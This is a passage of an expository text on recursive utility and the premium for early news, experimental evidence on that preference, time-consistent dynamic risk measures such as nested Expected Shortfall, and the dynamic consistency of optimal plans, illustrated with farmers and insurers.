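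Here s is the standard deviation of monthly shocks to consumption growth, a is the share of the slow component that survives from one month to the next, and k is the relative size of the shocks to that component. With Bansal and Yaron's values (s = 0.0078, a = 0.979, k = 0.044, β = 0.998) and a risk aversion of 10, the premium is 27 percent. Most of this comes from the slow component, because if k were 0, the last factor would fall from about 4.7 to 1 and the premium to about 7 percent.

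For other elasticities they used numerical methods:

| Model of consumption | Risk aversion | Elasticity of substitution | Timing premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Independent monthly growth | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability (Barro) | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, persistent changes in probability (Wachter) | 3 | 1 | 42% |

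Epstein and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would give up a quarter of lifetime consumption for news they cannot use. They admit this judgement is subjective, but point out that economists already rely on introspection to rule out very high levels of risk aversion. Anxiety cannot justify the premium within these models either, because recursive preferences do not allow people to change their minds about a gamble as its date approaches. People made anxious by waiting would do so, because their willingness to bear the gamble would depend on how long they still had to wait.

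Bringing the elasticity of substitution close to the inverse of risk aversion shrinks the premium. It is zero when growth is independent, risk aversion is 10 and the elasticity is 0.1. But Bansal and Yaron need an elasticity above 1, since lower values make the risk-free interest rate in their model too high or too volatile. Replacing the expected-utility certainty equivalent with Gul's roughly doubles the premium when growth is independent and both versions value a one-period gamble equally.

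Defenders of the model can reply that separating risk from time is worth accepting the timing premium as a drawback. Epstein and colleagues report that Epstein has always held this view, but the reply doesn't settle whether the drawback is too great.

Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz (2014), in *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty*, change the preference instead. In a 2024 revision, they put the premium for early news at 85 percent of wealth in a later calibration by Bansal and colleagues. They then make the agent more averse to near risks than to distant ones, as some experiments suggest people are. Early news turns all distant risk into risk about next period, which this agent dislikes most, so early news appeals to it much less. Their calibrated premium is close to zero, which is more plausible, and the model still matches the high average return on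 shares. However, the agent's choices among risky assets are no longer dynamically consistent, and recursive utility gave up reduction in order to keep that consistency.

### Paying with YouTube time

Epstein and colleagues knew of no experiment that measured how strongly people want early news about consumption. Experiments that pay money at different dates don't isolate this preference, because knowing one's income early helps with planning. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, therefore used something people had to consume on the spot. They recruited 61 participants for three sessions, the second a week after the first and the third four weeks after the second. In the second and third sessions, participants spent 90 minutes in the laboratory, divided into 30-second units. In each unit they either watched YouTube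 or did a deliberately dull task, moving sliders on a screen to a given value.

At the first session, participants made 14 choices between two options. Under option A, they would do 80 units of work in the second session and either 10 or 170 in the third, with a coin toss at the end of the first session deciding which. Option B had the same gamble for the third session, but the toss took place only when that session began. Option B's work in the second session varied across the choices, from 150 units down to 10. Someone who chose A when B required less work gave up video time to learn the result of the toss earlier.

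On average, participants gave up 4.52 percent of their total consumption, a little over four minutes of video, to learn the result five weeks earlier. Most were indifferent. A minority strongly preferred early news and accounted for most of the average, while nobody strongly preferred late news.

Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each participant's attitudes to risk, delay and uneven consumption, and used the constant-elasticity formula to predict that person's timing premium. The predictions did not correlate significantly with the premiums participants revealed. In the published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), the correlation is negative.

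The small average premium is compatible with the large ones in the financial models, since three hours in a laboratory involve far less risk than a lifetime of consumption. The failed prediction is stronger evidence against recursive utility as a description of individuals, because the condition α < ρ is supposed to identify who wants early news. Measurement noise could hide a positive correlation, but it does not easily explain a negative one.

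Other evidence is mixed. Meissner and Pfeiffer review earlier experiments, one of which found that most subjects preferred early resolution, while another found that timing mattered less to people's choices than risk or loss aversion. Epstein and colleagues cite studies outside the laboratory in which many people chose not to learn the results of medical tests, even though the results would have been useful. These people seem to prefer to find out later, at least about their health.

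### Worse in every state

Late news can also lead an agent to violate the monotonicity condition of Bommier and colleagues and choose a plan that turns out worse in every state. Let Ruth have the constant-elasticity form with β and ρ at ½ and α at −1, and let a toss at date 2 decide that season's harvest. She can choose between two plans:

| | Crates at date 1 | Crates at date 2 | Value if the good harvest were certain | Value if the bad harvest were certain | Value before the toss |
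| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 10 | 9 or 1 | 9.49 | 4.33 | 5.07 |
| Plan B | 4 | 16 or 4 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 5.13 |

Ruth would choose A if she knew the harvest would be good, and also if she knew it would be bad, but without knowing, she chooses B. By her own standards, she saves too much to make the last gamble less harsh. The late date of the news causes the problem, because if the toss took place at date 1, before she ate anything, she would value A at 5.95 and B at 5.54 and would choose A.

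A defender of recursive utility might answer that this is what disliking late risk means: Plan B makes the wait easier, and the values for a known harvest don't include the wait. But Ruth would then have to accept that she regrets her choice as soon as the toss is over, whichever way it falls, which is easier to accept as a description of a nervous person than as a standard for good decisions.

Both risk-sensitive preferences and Uzawa–Epstein preferences, in which the discount factor varies with consumption, are monotone. Bommier and Le Grand (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, prove that with monotone recursive preferences and uncertain income, greater risk aversion always increases saving, even when agents face borrowing limits. Stanca finds that, among preferences of the Kreps–Porteus type, only the risk-sensitive form combines monotonicity with a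 liking for early news and a strong version of aversion to persistence.

### The same preference written at date 0

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that monotone recursive preferences can be written in two ways. They study an agent who does not trust any single estimate of the probabilities and faces a fresh, equally unfamiliar shock in each period. If the preference is monotone and meets their other conditions, it has a recursive form,

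V = u(c₀) + βI₊₁(V′)

where the certainty equivalent I₊₁ covers only the next shock, and a date-0 form,

V = I₀[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …]

where I₀ covers the whole sequence of shocks at once. Both certainty equivalents are translation invariant: adding the same amount of utility in every state raises them by exactly that amount. Bommier and colleagues had already shown that monotonicity requires this of the one-step rule, but they gave only the recursive form.

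The two forms must agree, a condition Marinacci and colleagues call generalized rectangularity. Valuing the discounted total at once must give the same result as valuing what remains at each of the next nodes and then applying the one-step rule to those values, discounting once per step. They prove that I₊₁ determines I₀ uniquely, so an economist who knows how the agent treats the next shock can compute how the agent treats the entire future.

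Translation invariance also implies that being better off by the same amount in every state cannot make the agent more or less averse to unknown probabilities. This restriction arises because the agent consumes before the final date. Marinacci and colleagues find that when only a final payoff matters, recursion and monotonicity place no general restriction on the agent's attitude toward unknown probabilities.

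Judged from date 0, Ruth's risk-sensitive preference makes her more averse to a risk the later it resolves. Her first toss adds either 2.072 or 0 to total discounted utility, and her second adds either 1.865 or 0. Because the tosses are independent, she can apply the exponential certainty equivalent to each one separately and add the results. The risk coefficient is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for a toss she will see at date 1 and 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23 for one she will see at date 2. The first toss contributes 0.538. The second contributes 0.484 if she sees it at date 2 and 0.517 if she sees it at date 1, so the totals are 1.022 and 1.055.

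Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, argues that a rational agent should not pay for information that is of no use. Ruth would then have to use the same coefficient whatever the date of the news. With β below 1, she could do that only by becoming steadily less risk-averse over time. Traeger also requires the agent's attitude to risk to stay the same over time, and proves that an intrinsically risk-averse agent can meet both requirements only without pure impatience, which for Ruth means β = 1. Such an agent still gives less weight to the future when it is more uncertain, but weights a future without risk the same as the present.

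## Risk measures built one step at a time

Banks and insurers also have to value an uncertain future from one date to the next, but they want the answer in money because they use it to decide how much capital to hold. A risk measure turns an uncertain loss into such an amount. In *Dynamic risk measures*, Acciaio and Penner (2009) interpret it as the smallest sum that the holder must add to a position to make it acceptable. In *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures*, Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera (2016) trace research on time consistency to Koopmans and to Kreps and Porteus, and they trace the axioms for measuring financial risk to a 1999 paper by Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath. Both lines of work arrived at a backward recursion, and they differ mainly in whether the timing of a sure payment matters.

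### Conditions on a measure of loss

Let L and M be uncertain losses, with positive numbers for money lost, and let ρ(L) be the risk of L. The usual conditions on ρ are these:

- Monotone: if L is never larger than M, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M).
- Translation invariant: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any sure amount c. An insurer with an extra bill of 3 needs exactly 3 more in capital.
- Convex: ρ(λL + (1 − λ)M) ≤ λρ(L) + (1 − λ)ρ(M) for any λ between 0 and 1, so diversification never increases risk.
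- Positively homogeneous: ρ(aL) = aρ(L) for any a ≥ 0, so a position twice as large has twice the risk.

A measure that meets all four is coherent. Most work also sets ρ(0) = 0, which makes the measure normalised.

Expected Shortfall (ES) is coherent. At level 0.5, it is the average loss in the worst half of cases. Suppose wet and dry seasons are equally likely, and one contract loses 8 if the season is wet and nothing if it is dry, while another does the reverse. Each has an ES of 8. An insurer that holds half of each loses 4 either way, so its ES is 4.

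Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, recall that every coherent risk measure equals the expected loss under the worst distribution in some set. For ES at level 0.5, the set contains every probability distribution that at most doubles the probability of any outcome.

The entropic risk measure, (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] with γ > 0, is convex but not coherent, because doubling a risky position more than doubles its risk. Apart from the sign, it is the certainty equivalent from Ruth's risk-sensitive preference, applied to money instead of utility.

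### A ranking that reverses

Suppose an insurer must choose between two positions, X and Y. A fair coin toss at date 1 leads to node u or node d, and a second toss determines the loss at date 2.

| | Loss after u | Loss after d | ES at u | ES at d | ES taken once, at date 0 | Nested ES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 or 8 | 6 or 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Y | 7.5 or 7.5 | 0 or 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

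Y is less risky than X at both date-1 nodes. But at date 0 the insurer averages the two largest of four equally likely losses, which gives (8 + 6)/2 = 7 for X and (7.5 + 7.5)/2 = 7.5 for Y. So it chooses X, even though it knows it will prefer Y at date 1 whatever happens.

The reversal occurs because the calculations average different outcomes. At node u the insurer considers only the worse of two outcomes, so the loss of 8 is not averaged with anything else. At date 0 the worst half also includes a loss of 6 from the other node, so the two are averaged. Y's worst half lies entirely at u, so its advantage at d does not affect the date 0 calculation.

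Nested ES applies the measure one step at a time, from the last date backwards. The insurer first works out the risk at each node, 8 and 6 for X, and then takes the ES of those two numbers as though they were losses due at date 1. The nested ES is 8 for X, which is the worst half of 8 and 6, and 7.5 for Y, so the order at date 0 now agrees with the order at both nodes.

Iancu and colleagues report that practitioners mostly use the single calculation and repeat it at each date, using the information available then. This method is simple to specify and calibrate, and its inconsistency may go unnoticed until somebody compares the rankings across dates.

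### Why consistency requires nesting

Under fairly weak conditions, only nesting rules out such reversals. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* (Riedel, 2004) added dynamic consistency to the axioms of coherence. Bielecki and colleagues credit it as the first study of dynamic risk measures for streams of payments. Under Riedel's axioms, risk is the worst conditional expectation of discounted future losses over a set of probability distributions, and this set must satisfy a consistency condition.

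The more general theorem does not need coherence. In *Risk Budgeting Allocation for Dynamic Risk Measures*, Pesenti, Jaimungal and colleagues (2023) attribute it to Cheridito, Delbaen and Kupper's *Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures for Bounded Discrete-Time Processes* (2004, published as an article in 2006) and Andrzej Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010). Ruszczyński used nested measures to plan sequences of decisions.

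Let Xₜ be the loss due at date t, and let Rₜ(Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁, …, X_T) be the risk, assessed at date t, of all losses due from t through the final date T. Rₜ satisfies three conditions at every date t. A stream without losses has zero risk. Increasing the losses never lowers the risk. If the insurer knows at date t that it must pay an extra amount c, at date t or t+1, Rₜ rises by exactly c.

The measure is time consistent if the following always holds: when two streams have the same payments before some later date s, and one is no riskier than the other at every node of date s, it is also no riskier now. The theorem is that this holds exactly when

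Rₜ = Xₜ + ρₜ(Xₜ₊₁ + ρₜ₊₁(Xₜ₊₂ + … + ρ_T₋₁(X_T) …))

where each ρₜ covers a single step and is normalised, monotone and translation invariant.

To see why nesting is sufficient, take two streams that agree before date s, and suppose the first is no riskier than the second at every node of date s. At date s − 1, the insurer applies the same monotone rule ρₛ₋₁ to both streams' risk values from date s, so the first stream is still no riskier. Adding the same payment due at date s − 1 to both does not change the order. Repeating this step for each earlier date shows that the first stream is also no riskier at present.

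The other direction starts with a consistent measure and any stream. Let r be the risk at date t + 1 of everything due from then on, so that r is a known number at each node of that date. A simpler stream has the same payment at date t, a payment of r at date t + 1, and none afterwards. By translation invariance and normalisation, its risk at date t + 1 is also r. Since the two streams are equally risky at every node of that date, consistency, applied in both directions, makes them equally risky at date t. The simpler stream's risk at date t is Xₜ + ρₜ(r), and expanding r in the same way gives the formula.

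This argument needs the valuation at each date to include the payment due then. Tam and colleagues state the condition only for later payments, so it would also allow an insurer that values a date-1 loss at its average and all later losses by nested ES. If a coin toss at date 1 sets a loss at 0 or 8, this insurer assigns it a risk of 4 when payment is immediate and 8 when payment is due at date 2. The looser wording causes no problem in their paper, because they assume from the outset that every agent uses a nested measure.

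Cheridito and colleagues also show that an insurer can choose any one-step rule for each date, however different the rules are, and their composition will be consistent. But they prove that a date-0 measure has at most one consistent continuation if it is relevant, meaning that it assigns positive risk to any loss that has positive probability and no gain to offset it.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, give a formula that recovers the risk at a later node from the risk measure at date 0. On a tree, the risk at a node is the smallest amount m for which a position that bears the loss minus m if the node occurs, and nothing otherwise, is acceptable at date 0. For X and node u under nested ES, this position loses −m or 8 − m after u and 0 after d. Its date-0 risk is positive for any m below 8 and zero at m = 8, so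 the risk at u is 8. If the measure is consistent, all the insurer's later valuations can therefore be computed from its valuations at date 0.

### What nesting costs

Applying a risk measure at every step can quickly increase the measured risk. Suppose an insurer faces ten independent fair tosses, one at each date, and each costs it either 8 or nothing. The average total is 40. ES at level 0.5, applied once to the total, is about 49.8. Nested ES is 80, because the worst half of cases at each step is a lost toss. The insurer would hold enough capital for ten losses in a row, which have a probability of about one in a thousand.

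Iancu and colleagues heard from managers who felt that nested measures could be "overly conservative". Nesting Value at Risk, which is the loss at a chosen percentile, produces extreme percentiles of numbers that are already extreme percentiles. Nested measures are also harder to explain. With ES at level 0.5, each step has a clear meaning, since today's number is the average of tomorrow's requirement in the worst half of cases. After several steps, though, the number need not be the average over any fixed share of final losses, so an insurer that says it uses ES "at level 0.5" has told its regulator little about how careful it is.

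But nesting doesn't always increase measured risk, as Iancu and colleagues point out. Suppose the insurer has a ¼ chance of learning at date 1 that it will lose 10, and otherwise has a one-in-three chance of losing 10 at date 2. The overall chance of the loss is one half, so ES taken once is 10. At the uncertain node, ES is 6.67. The two nodes contribute equally to the worst half at date 1, so nested ES is (10 + 6.67)/2 ≈ 8.33.

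An insurer can instead bound the single calculation from below and above with two consistent ones. Iancu and colleagues show that replacing the risk measure with an expectation at any one stage gives a lower bound, while using the worst case at the last stage gives an upper bound. In this example, taking an expectation at the last stage gives a lower bound of 6.67, and the upper bound is 10. Calculating how tight such bounds are is computationally hard in general, though easier for ES.

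Another response could be to require less than full consistency. A minimal test could be that a position acceptable in every scenario tomorrow should be acceptable today, and a position rejected in every scenario tomorrow should be rejected today. Acciaio and Penner list these conditions among the weakest notions in use. ES calculated only once fails even the acceptance condition. Suppose that with probability ¼ nothing happens, and otherwise the insurer loses 10 with probability one third and gains 20 with probability two thirds. At date 1 the ES is 0 at either node, so the position is acceptable whatever the news. At date 0 the worst half of cases consists of a loss of 10 and a loss of nothing in equal parts, so the ES is 5. An insurer using this measure would reject a position today that it is certain to accept tomorrow, so the single calculation has a problem even if economists set the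 standard of consistency too high.

### When only the final odds count

Users of risk measures often also want law invariance, which means that the risk of a loss at date 0 depends only on its probability distribution. Two losses with the same distribution then need the same capital, and an analyst can estimate the risk from data on losses alone. ES taken once is law invariant.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, found that consistency leaves almost no room for this property. They consider a dynamic measure of a final loss L that is normalised, monotone, translation invariant and relevant, in a model where every period brings a fresh, independent and continuously distributed source of randomness. The measure is law invariant and time consistent if and only if it is entropic at every date, with the same γ throughout:

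ρₜ(L) = (1/γ) log Eₜ[exp(γL)]

The parameter γ can be any real number or ∞. The measure is the expected loss at γ = 0 and the worst-case loss at γ = ∞. It is convex exactly when γ ≥ 0, including γ = ∞, and coherent only when γ is 0 or ∞. A regulator who requires coherence, consistency and law invariance can therefore use only the expected loss, which ignores risk, or the worst-case loss.

Their proof uses small coin tosses. Because the measure is law invariant and consistent, a fresh toss for a gain or loss of ε requires the same capital at date 0 as at any later node. The insurer can then value any plan that keeps tossing until the running total hits one of several limits, and such plans can approximate any distribution of final losses. The capital required for very small tosses, which γ describes, therefore determines the capital required for every other risk.

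Kupper and Schachermayer note that, under their conditions, the combined risk of two independent losses must equal the sum of their separate risks, since one could resolve at date 1 and the other at date 2. This simpler consequence is enough to rule out ES. At the 50% level, a coin toss that loses either 0 or 8 has an ES of 8, but two independent tosses together have an ES of (16 + 8)/2 = 12 instead of 16.

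Law invariance is closely related to the reduction of compound lotteries, which recursive utility gives up. If only the odds of the final loss matter, it can't matter when or in how many stages the news arrives. Kupper and Schachermayer's other theorem shows that, under strict monotonicity and some continuity conditions but without assuming translation invariance, a law-invariant and consistent valuation of a final payoff must be an expected-utility certainty equivalent, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). Karni and Schmeidler had a similar result. Adding translation invariance restricts u to linear and exponential functions.

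Beiglböck and colleagues prove that the entropic result needs only two periods, whereas Kupper and Schachermayer used infinitely many. They also argue that ordinary law invariance is too strong when information arrives over time. Their alternative, adapted law invariance, requires two losses to have equal risk only if they have the same odds and news about them arrives in the same way. A risk measure satisfies this requirement, along with consistency, relevance and a continuity condition, exactly when it is nested and each one-step rule depends only on the odds of the next date's values, as seen from the current node, which is true of nested ES.

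Nested ES can depend heavily on how news arrives. For a loss of 10 with probability ¼, nested ES at level 0.5 is 5 if the insurer learns the result all at once, at either date. If the loss occurs only when two successive fair tosses both come up tails, nested ES is 10, because the requirement is already 10 after the first tail. The entropic measure with γ = ½ gives 7.27 in every case.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the capital is for. An insurer that must meet its requirement again at date 1 has a reason to prepare for the jump to 10. If an insurer only has to cover the final loss, it is holding twice as much capital for the same probability of covering that loss.

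### No reason to smooth payments

Recursive utility and nested risk measures share much of their structure. *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (2017) shows that time consistency alone leads to a nested formula, in which some function combines the present with the value of the future and increases with that value. In a nested risk measure, Ruszczyński's conditions of translation invariance and normalisation make this function addition. The corresponding function in recursive utility is the time aggregator V, which can be curved.

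This has a strong consequence for streams of money. A payment X₁ due at date 1 is a known amount by then, so the insurer can move it inside the next step without changing anything:

ρ₀(X₁ + ρ₁(X₂)) = ρ₀(ρ₁(X₁ + X₂))

Tam and colleagues use this to show that an agent's risk at date 0 depends on the total of a stream of payments and on how that total becomes known, but not on the dates of the payments. If Ruth sold her crop and judged the money this way, she would be indifferent between 9 now and 1 later, 5 at each date, and 10 now and nothing later. With her square-root utility over crates and no discounting, the same three streams are worth 4, 4.47 and 3.16. Her concave u gives her a reason to smooth consumption, which translation invariance in money removes. Translation invariance also makes it harder to choose an efficient allocation among several agents, since they can exchange payments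 across dates without changing anyone's valuation.

Translation invariance also prevents the reversal in Ruth's preference that occurred when she combined dates before dealing with risk, because a sure amount adds the same value to every option and so can't make her more willing to gamble. The drawback is that she must dislike a given gamble equally whether she is rich or nearly destitute.

Agents with the monotone recursive preferences that Marinacci and colleagues study also have a translation-invariant certainty equivalent, so they in effect apply a nested risk measure to utility, discounting at each step. They can still want to smooth consumption, because an extra crate adds more utility on a lean day than on a good one.

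The assumption is easier to defend for money. Cheridito and colleagues suppose that people can borrow and lend at a single risk-free rate, and they express every amount in units of a cash account opened at date 0. Someone with such an account can turn 9 now and 1 later into 5 and 5, so there is little reason to value the two differently. Farmers whose tomatoes spoil and households that can't borrow have no such account.

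The date of a payment can matter even in finance. Cheridito and colleagues apply their measures to the running value of a position, such as a company's equity, rather than to separate payments. Their framework allows a company to value its future as the smaller of today's equity and the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value. Losing 8 this year and regaining it next year is then worse than no change, although the payments add up to zero in both cases. Such a company would pay to avoid the dip, like the agent who judges a stream by its worst day.

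## Why a judgement at the first date can hold at every later date

Recursive utility and nested risk measures both compute the value at date 0 from the values at later nodes. Improving a plan at a later node therefore changes an input to the date-0 value. If every such improvement raises the date-0 value, a plan that is best at date 0 cannot be improved later. This is the main argument for judging a plan only at date 0, and it works for one agent or many.

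### One agent

Let W(n) be Ruth's value at node n, counting what she eats there and everything that may follow. Under a recursive preference,

W(n) = F(cₙ, W(m₁), …, W(mₖ))

where cₙ is her consumption at n and m₁ to mₖ are the nodes that may come next. F combines the time aggregator and the certainty equivalent, and it may differ from node to node. The argument only needs F to rise strictly whenever W rises at a next node of positive probability.

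Suppose plan A is the best feasible plan at date 0, but at some node n of positive probability Ruth could switch to something she values more. Let plan B be the same as A except that it makes the switch at n.

1. At n, Ruth values B more than A.
2. At the node just before n, she eats the same under both plans, and her values on the other branches are the same too. Only W(n) differs. It is higher under B, so her value at this earlier node is also higher under B.
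3. The same step applies to the node before that one, and so on back to date 0.

Ruth therefore values B more than A at date 0, so A was not optimal. A plan that is optimal at date 0 must have an optimal continuation at every node of positive probability.

B also has to be feasible. Ruth's tomatoes spoil, so what she eats after a wet season puts no limit on what she could eat after a dry one. If she could store them, the switch could use only the stock that plan A leaves her at n. The argument can fail if a rule ties branches together. For example, if Ruth's contract requires the same ration in wet and dry years, she may see an improvement once the season is wet that she could not have written into the contract without making the dry branch worse.

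### Johnsen and Donaldson's conditions

Donaldson and Johnsen (1985), in *The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans*, worked out which preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that an agent who reaches a node still ranks the options there as it did at date 0. Epstein bases his account of consistency on theirs.

With two dates and S possible states at the second, dynamically consistent preferences have the form

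U = F(c₀, v₁(c₁), …, v_S(c_S))

where v_s is the agent's utility once state s has occurred, and F is strictly increasing in each v_s. Cass (2008), in *Utility-Based Utility*, starts from the same form and credits Johnsen and Donaldson with showing that it is necessary as well as sufficient. The replacement argument shows why it is sufficient. To see why it is necessary, suppose that Ruth no longer cares about the dry branch once the season is wet. Her ranking of what to do in a wet season then doesn't depend on her plans for a dry one, and if she is consistent, the same is true of her ranking at date 0. One number can therefore stand for the whole wet branch, and a higher number must mean a better plan. Cass extends the form to many dates by working backwards from the last.

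These conditions are quite weak. They do not involve probabilities, and Cass treats discounted expected utility as the special case in which F is linear in the later utilities. Johnsen and Donaldson also let later utility depend on past consumption, so Ruth may have habits. The replacement still works because a switch from n onwards does not change what she ate before n or anything on the other branches.

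### Several agents

Suppose Ruth and Omar's agreement is Pareto optimal at date 0, and that at some node n they could divide the remaining crops in a different way that one of them prefers and the other finds no worse. They could then adopt the new division from n onwards and keep the rest of the original agreement unchanged. Their shares would still add up to the total crop at every node, so the new agreement is feasible.

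We can now work back to date 0 through Ruth's recursion and Omar's separately. Whoever gains at date n also gains at date 0, and whoever is indifferent at date n has the same date-0 value as before. The new agreement therefore makes one of them better off at date 0 and neither worse off, so the original was not Pareto optimal. If the definition of optimality also requires each farmer to do at least as well at date 0 as on their own land, the new agreement meets that requirement because the old one did.

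The farmers' earlier wasteful plan splits the crops evenly, except that each farmer keeps their own second crop after a wet first season. Suppose both farmers have preferences of the constant-elasticity form, with β and ρ at ½ and α at −1. At the wet node, the coming gamble between 9 crates and 1 is worth only 1.8 crates to each farmer, and the node as a whole is worth 3.2, compared with 5 under an even split. At date 0, the plan has a certainty equivalent of 3.90 crates for each farmer, compared with 5 if they always split evenly, so it fails the date-0 test.

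Ruth and Omar need not have similar preferences. Each can have their own aggregator and attitude to risk, and neither needs to have expected utility, or even to dislike risk. Apart from feasibility, the proof assumes the following:

- Every agent's preference is strictly monotone, so an improvement at any node of positive probability raises that agent's value at date 0.
- The agents share knowledge of the tree. They know what the total will be at each node, they can all see which node they have reached, and they agree on which nodes are possible.
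- Tastes do not change. When an agent reaches node n, they judge by the same W(n) that went into their value at date 0.

### Updating that changes the ranking

When the last assumption fails, people may have a reason to trade again later even if they could trade claims on every future event at the start. Donaldson and Selden (1981) gave an example with two agents in *Arrow-Debreu Preferences and the Reopening of Contingent Claims Markets*. Economists had commonly held that people in this position would have no reason to trade again.

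A smaller version has two seasons and no consumption at date 0. If the first season is wet, the total crop is 8 crates in the first season and 4 in the second. If it is dry, the total crop is 4 and then 8. The two cases are equally likely. Omar has expected utility with u(c) = −1/c. Ruth averages 1/c across the two nodes at each date, squares each average, and prefers plans with a smaller sum of squares. Like the Selden–Stux form, her criterion evaluates the risk at each date separately, as seen from date 0.

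An even split is Pareto optimal at date 0, because Ruth and Omar would then exchange small amounts between any two nodes at the same rate. But suppose the season is wet and Ruth updates her probabilities, so that the dry branch drops out. Her total is now 1/4² + 1/2² = 0.3125. If she gives Omar 0.3 crates today for 0.05 crates next season, her total falls to 0.311 and Omar's sum of 1/c falls from 0.75 to 0.745, so both gain. She would have refused to write the same trade into the agreement at date 0, because it would have raised her total from 0.281 to 0.284.

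Ruth could stick to her date-0 ranking, but she would have to keep giving the dry season a probability of one half after it had failed to arrive. Donaldson and Selden find this somewhat arbitrary, since she would be ignoring information she has. In their view, when she updates she is using new information, and her underlying preferences do not change. In Epstein's terminology, updating counts as changing tastes, because her later ranking is no longer the one contained in her date-0 utility.

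An economist can always avoid the problem by defining later preferences as the date-0 ranking with everything outside the current branch held fixed. Preferences are then consistent by construction, as Backus and colleagues put it, and a date-0 optimum stays optimal for almost any utility function. But we then learn little from the result about how Ruth will want to behave once the season is wet. We learn more if her preference is recursive, because she can compute W(n) from what lies ahead, and her answer still agrees with her date-0 ranking.

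Debreu wrote that his treatment of uncertainty in the Arrow–Debreu model allowed utility functions as general as those in any other equilibrium model. Cass accepts that this is formally true but calls it misleading. His reason is that in practice people trade some assets now and buy goods later, and Arrow's proof that such trading can replace a single market at date 0 makes sense only if people will later want to carry out their plans.

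### Disagreement about the odds

The farmers can disagree about how likely a wet season is. Anderson lets agents hold different beliefs, and even remain wrong forever, but requires them to agree on which states are possible. If Ruth and Omar both thought a flood impossible, they could agree at date 0 on any absurd division of the crop after a flood without changing their date-0 values. If only Omar thought it impossible, the argument would usually still hold, because they could give Ruth some of any gain available after the flood, which would raise her date-0 value.

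Different beliefs do matter in hindsight. Suppose both farmers have logarithmic utility and also eat at date 0, and Ruth thinks a wet season four times as likely as Omar does. In an optimal agreement, the ratio of her wet-season crates to her date-0 crates is four times his. If the season turns out wet, both would have done better had she eaten more at the start and he more now. But they have already eaten the date-0 crates, so they have no trade left to make. Donaldson and Selden cite a 1973 result by Ross Starr that, with expected utility, the allocations that are optimal before the event match those that are optimal after it only if people hold identical beliefs. The test at each node is less demanding, because it requires only that the agents cannot improve what remains, each judging by their own updated beliefs.

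The assumption that everyone can see which node they have reached is harder to relax. If Ruth alone knows how much she has picked, a better division may be impossible to carry out because it depends on what she reports. Holmstrom and Myerson's example of a rule that everyone may later reject is set in this kind of economy.

### When a date-0 value ignores a node

Nested Expected Shortfall satisfies every condition that Tam and colleagues impose on an agent's risk measure, but it is not strictly monotone. Suppose two insurers both use it at level 0.5. At date 1, node u and node d are equally likely. At u, each insurer loses 10 for certain. At d, a fair coin toss decides which insurer loses 4 and which loses nothing.

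| | Each insurer's risk at u | Each insurer's risk at d | Each insurer's risk at date 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each bears its own loss at d | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| They share the loss equally at d | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The total loss at d is 4 whichever way the toss falls, so the insurers could share it and each have a sure loss of 2. This would halve the risk of both at no cost to either. But at date 0 the worst half of cases is node u, so the figure for d does not affect the calculation unless it exceeds 10.

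The wasteful arrangement therefore passes the date-0 test. No rearrangement can lower one insurer's date-0 risk without raising the other's, because both are already 10, neither can be lower than that insurer's risk at u, and the two risks at u must add up to at least 20, the total loss there. Much worse arrangements also pass. For example, the insurers could add a bet at d so that the toss decides which of them loses 10 and which gains 6. Each would then have a risk of 10 at d, five times as much as with sharing, but its date-0 risk would still be 10.

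Step 2 of the replacement proof fails because a lower risk at d does not lower the risk at the node before it. Nested ES is still time consistent in the sense used for risk measures, which requires only that a stream that is no riskier than another later is also no riskier now. Kubler and colleagues use a version of Johnsen and Donaldson's definition that works in the other direction. If one plan is at least as good as another now, it must also be at least as good at the later node where the two differ. The insurers' preferences violate this, because bearing their own losses is as good as sharing them at date 0 but worse at d. Two authors can therefore both call preferences "time consistent" and disagree about whether a date-0 optimum can be wasteful later.

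Nested ES is also relevant, so a loss at d would affect its value if there were no gains or losses elsewhere. This does not help the insurers, because the loss of 10 at u prevents what happens at d from affecting that value.

Some recursive utilities share this problem with risk measures. The agent who judges a stream by its worst day has such a utility and ignores improvements on every other day. Anderson's risk-sensitive agents avoid the problem because the exponential certainty equivalent gives every possible node some weight.

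Judging at every date rules out the insurers' arrangement, because sharing lowers both risks at d without raising any at date 0. Tam and colleagues use their own replacement argument to link optimality at all dates together to optimality at each date separately. They need only ordinary monotonicity, because under their criterion an improvement at d counts even if the date-0 values stay the same.

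### How much the failure matters

A small change to the risk measure restores strict monotonicity. Suppose each insurer gives 90 percent weight to ES and 10 percent to the average loss at every step. The measure is still coherent, and sharing at d now lowers each insurer's date-0 risk from 9.69 to 9.60. The wasteful arrangement therefore fails the date-0 test.

The gain at date 0 can be very small, though. With the entropic measure at γ = 1, which is strictly monotone, sharing cuts each insurer's risk at d from 3.33 to 2 but lowers the risk at date 0 by less than 0.001. An analyst who searches for an optimum by computer and stops within 0.01 of it could easily accept the wasteful arrangement. The proof covers only exact optima. A plan that is nearly optimal at date 0 may be far from optimal at a node that is unlikely or to which the agents give little weight.

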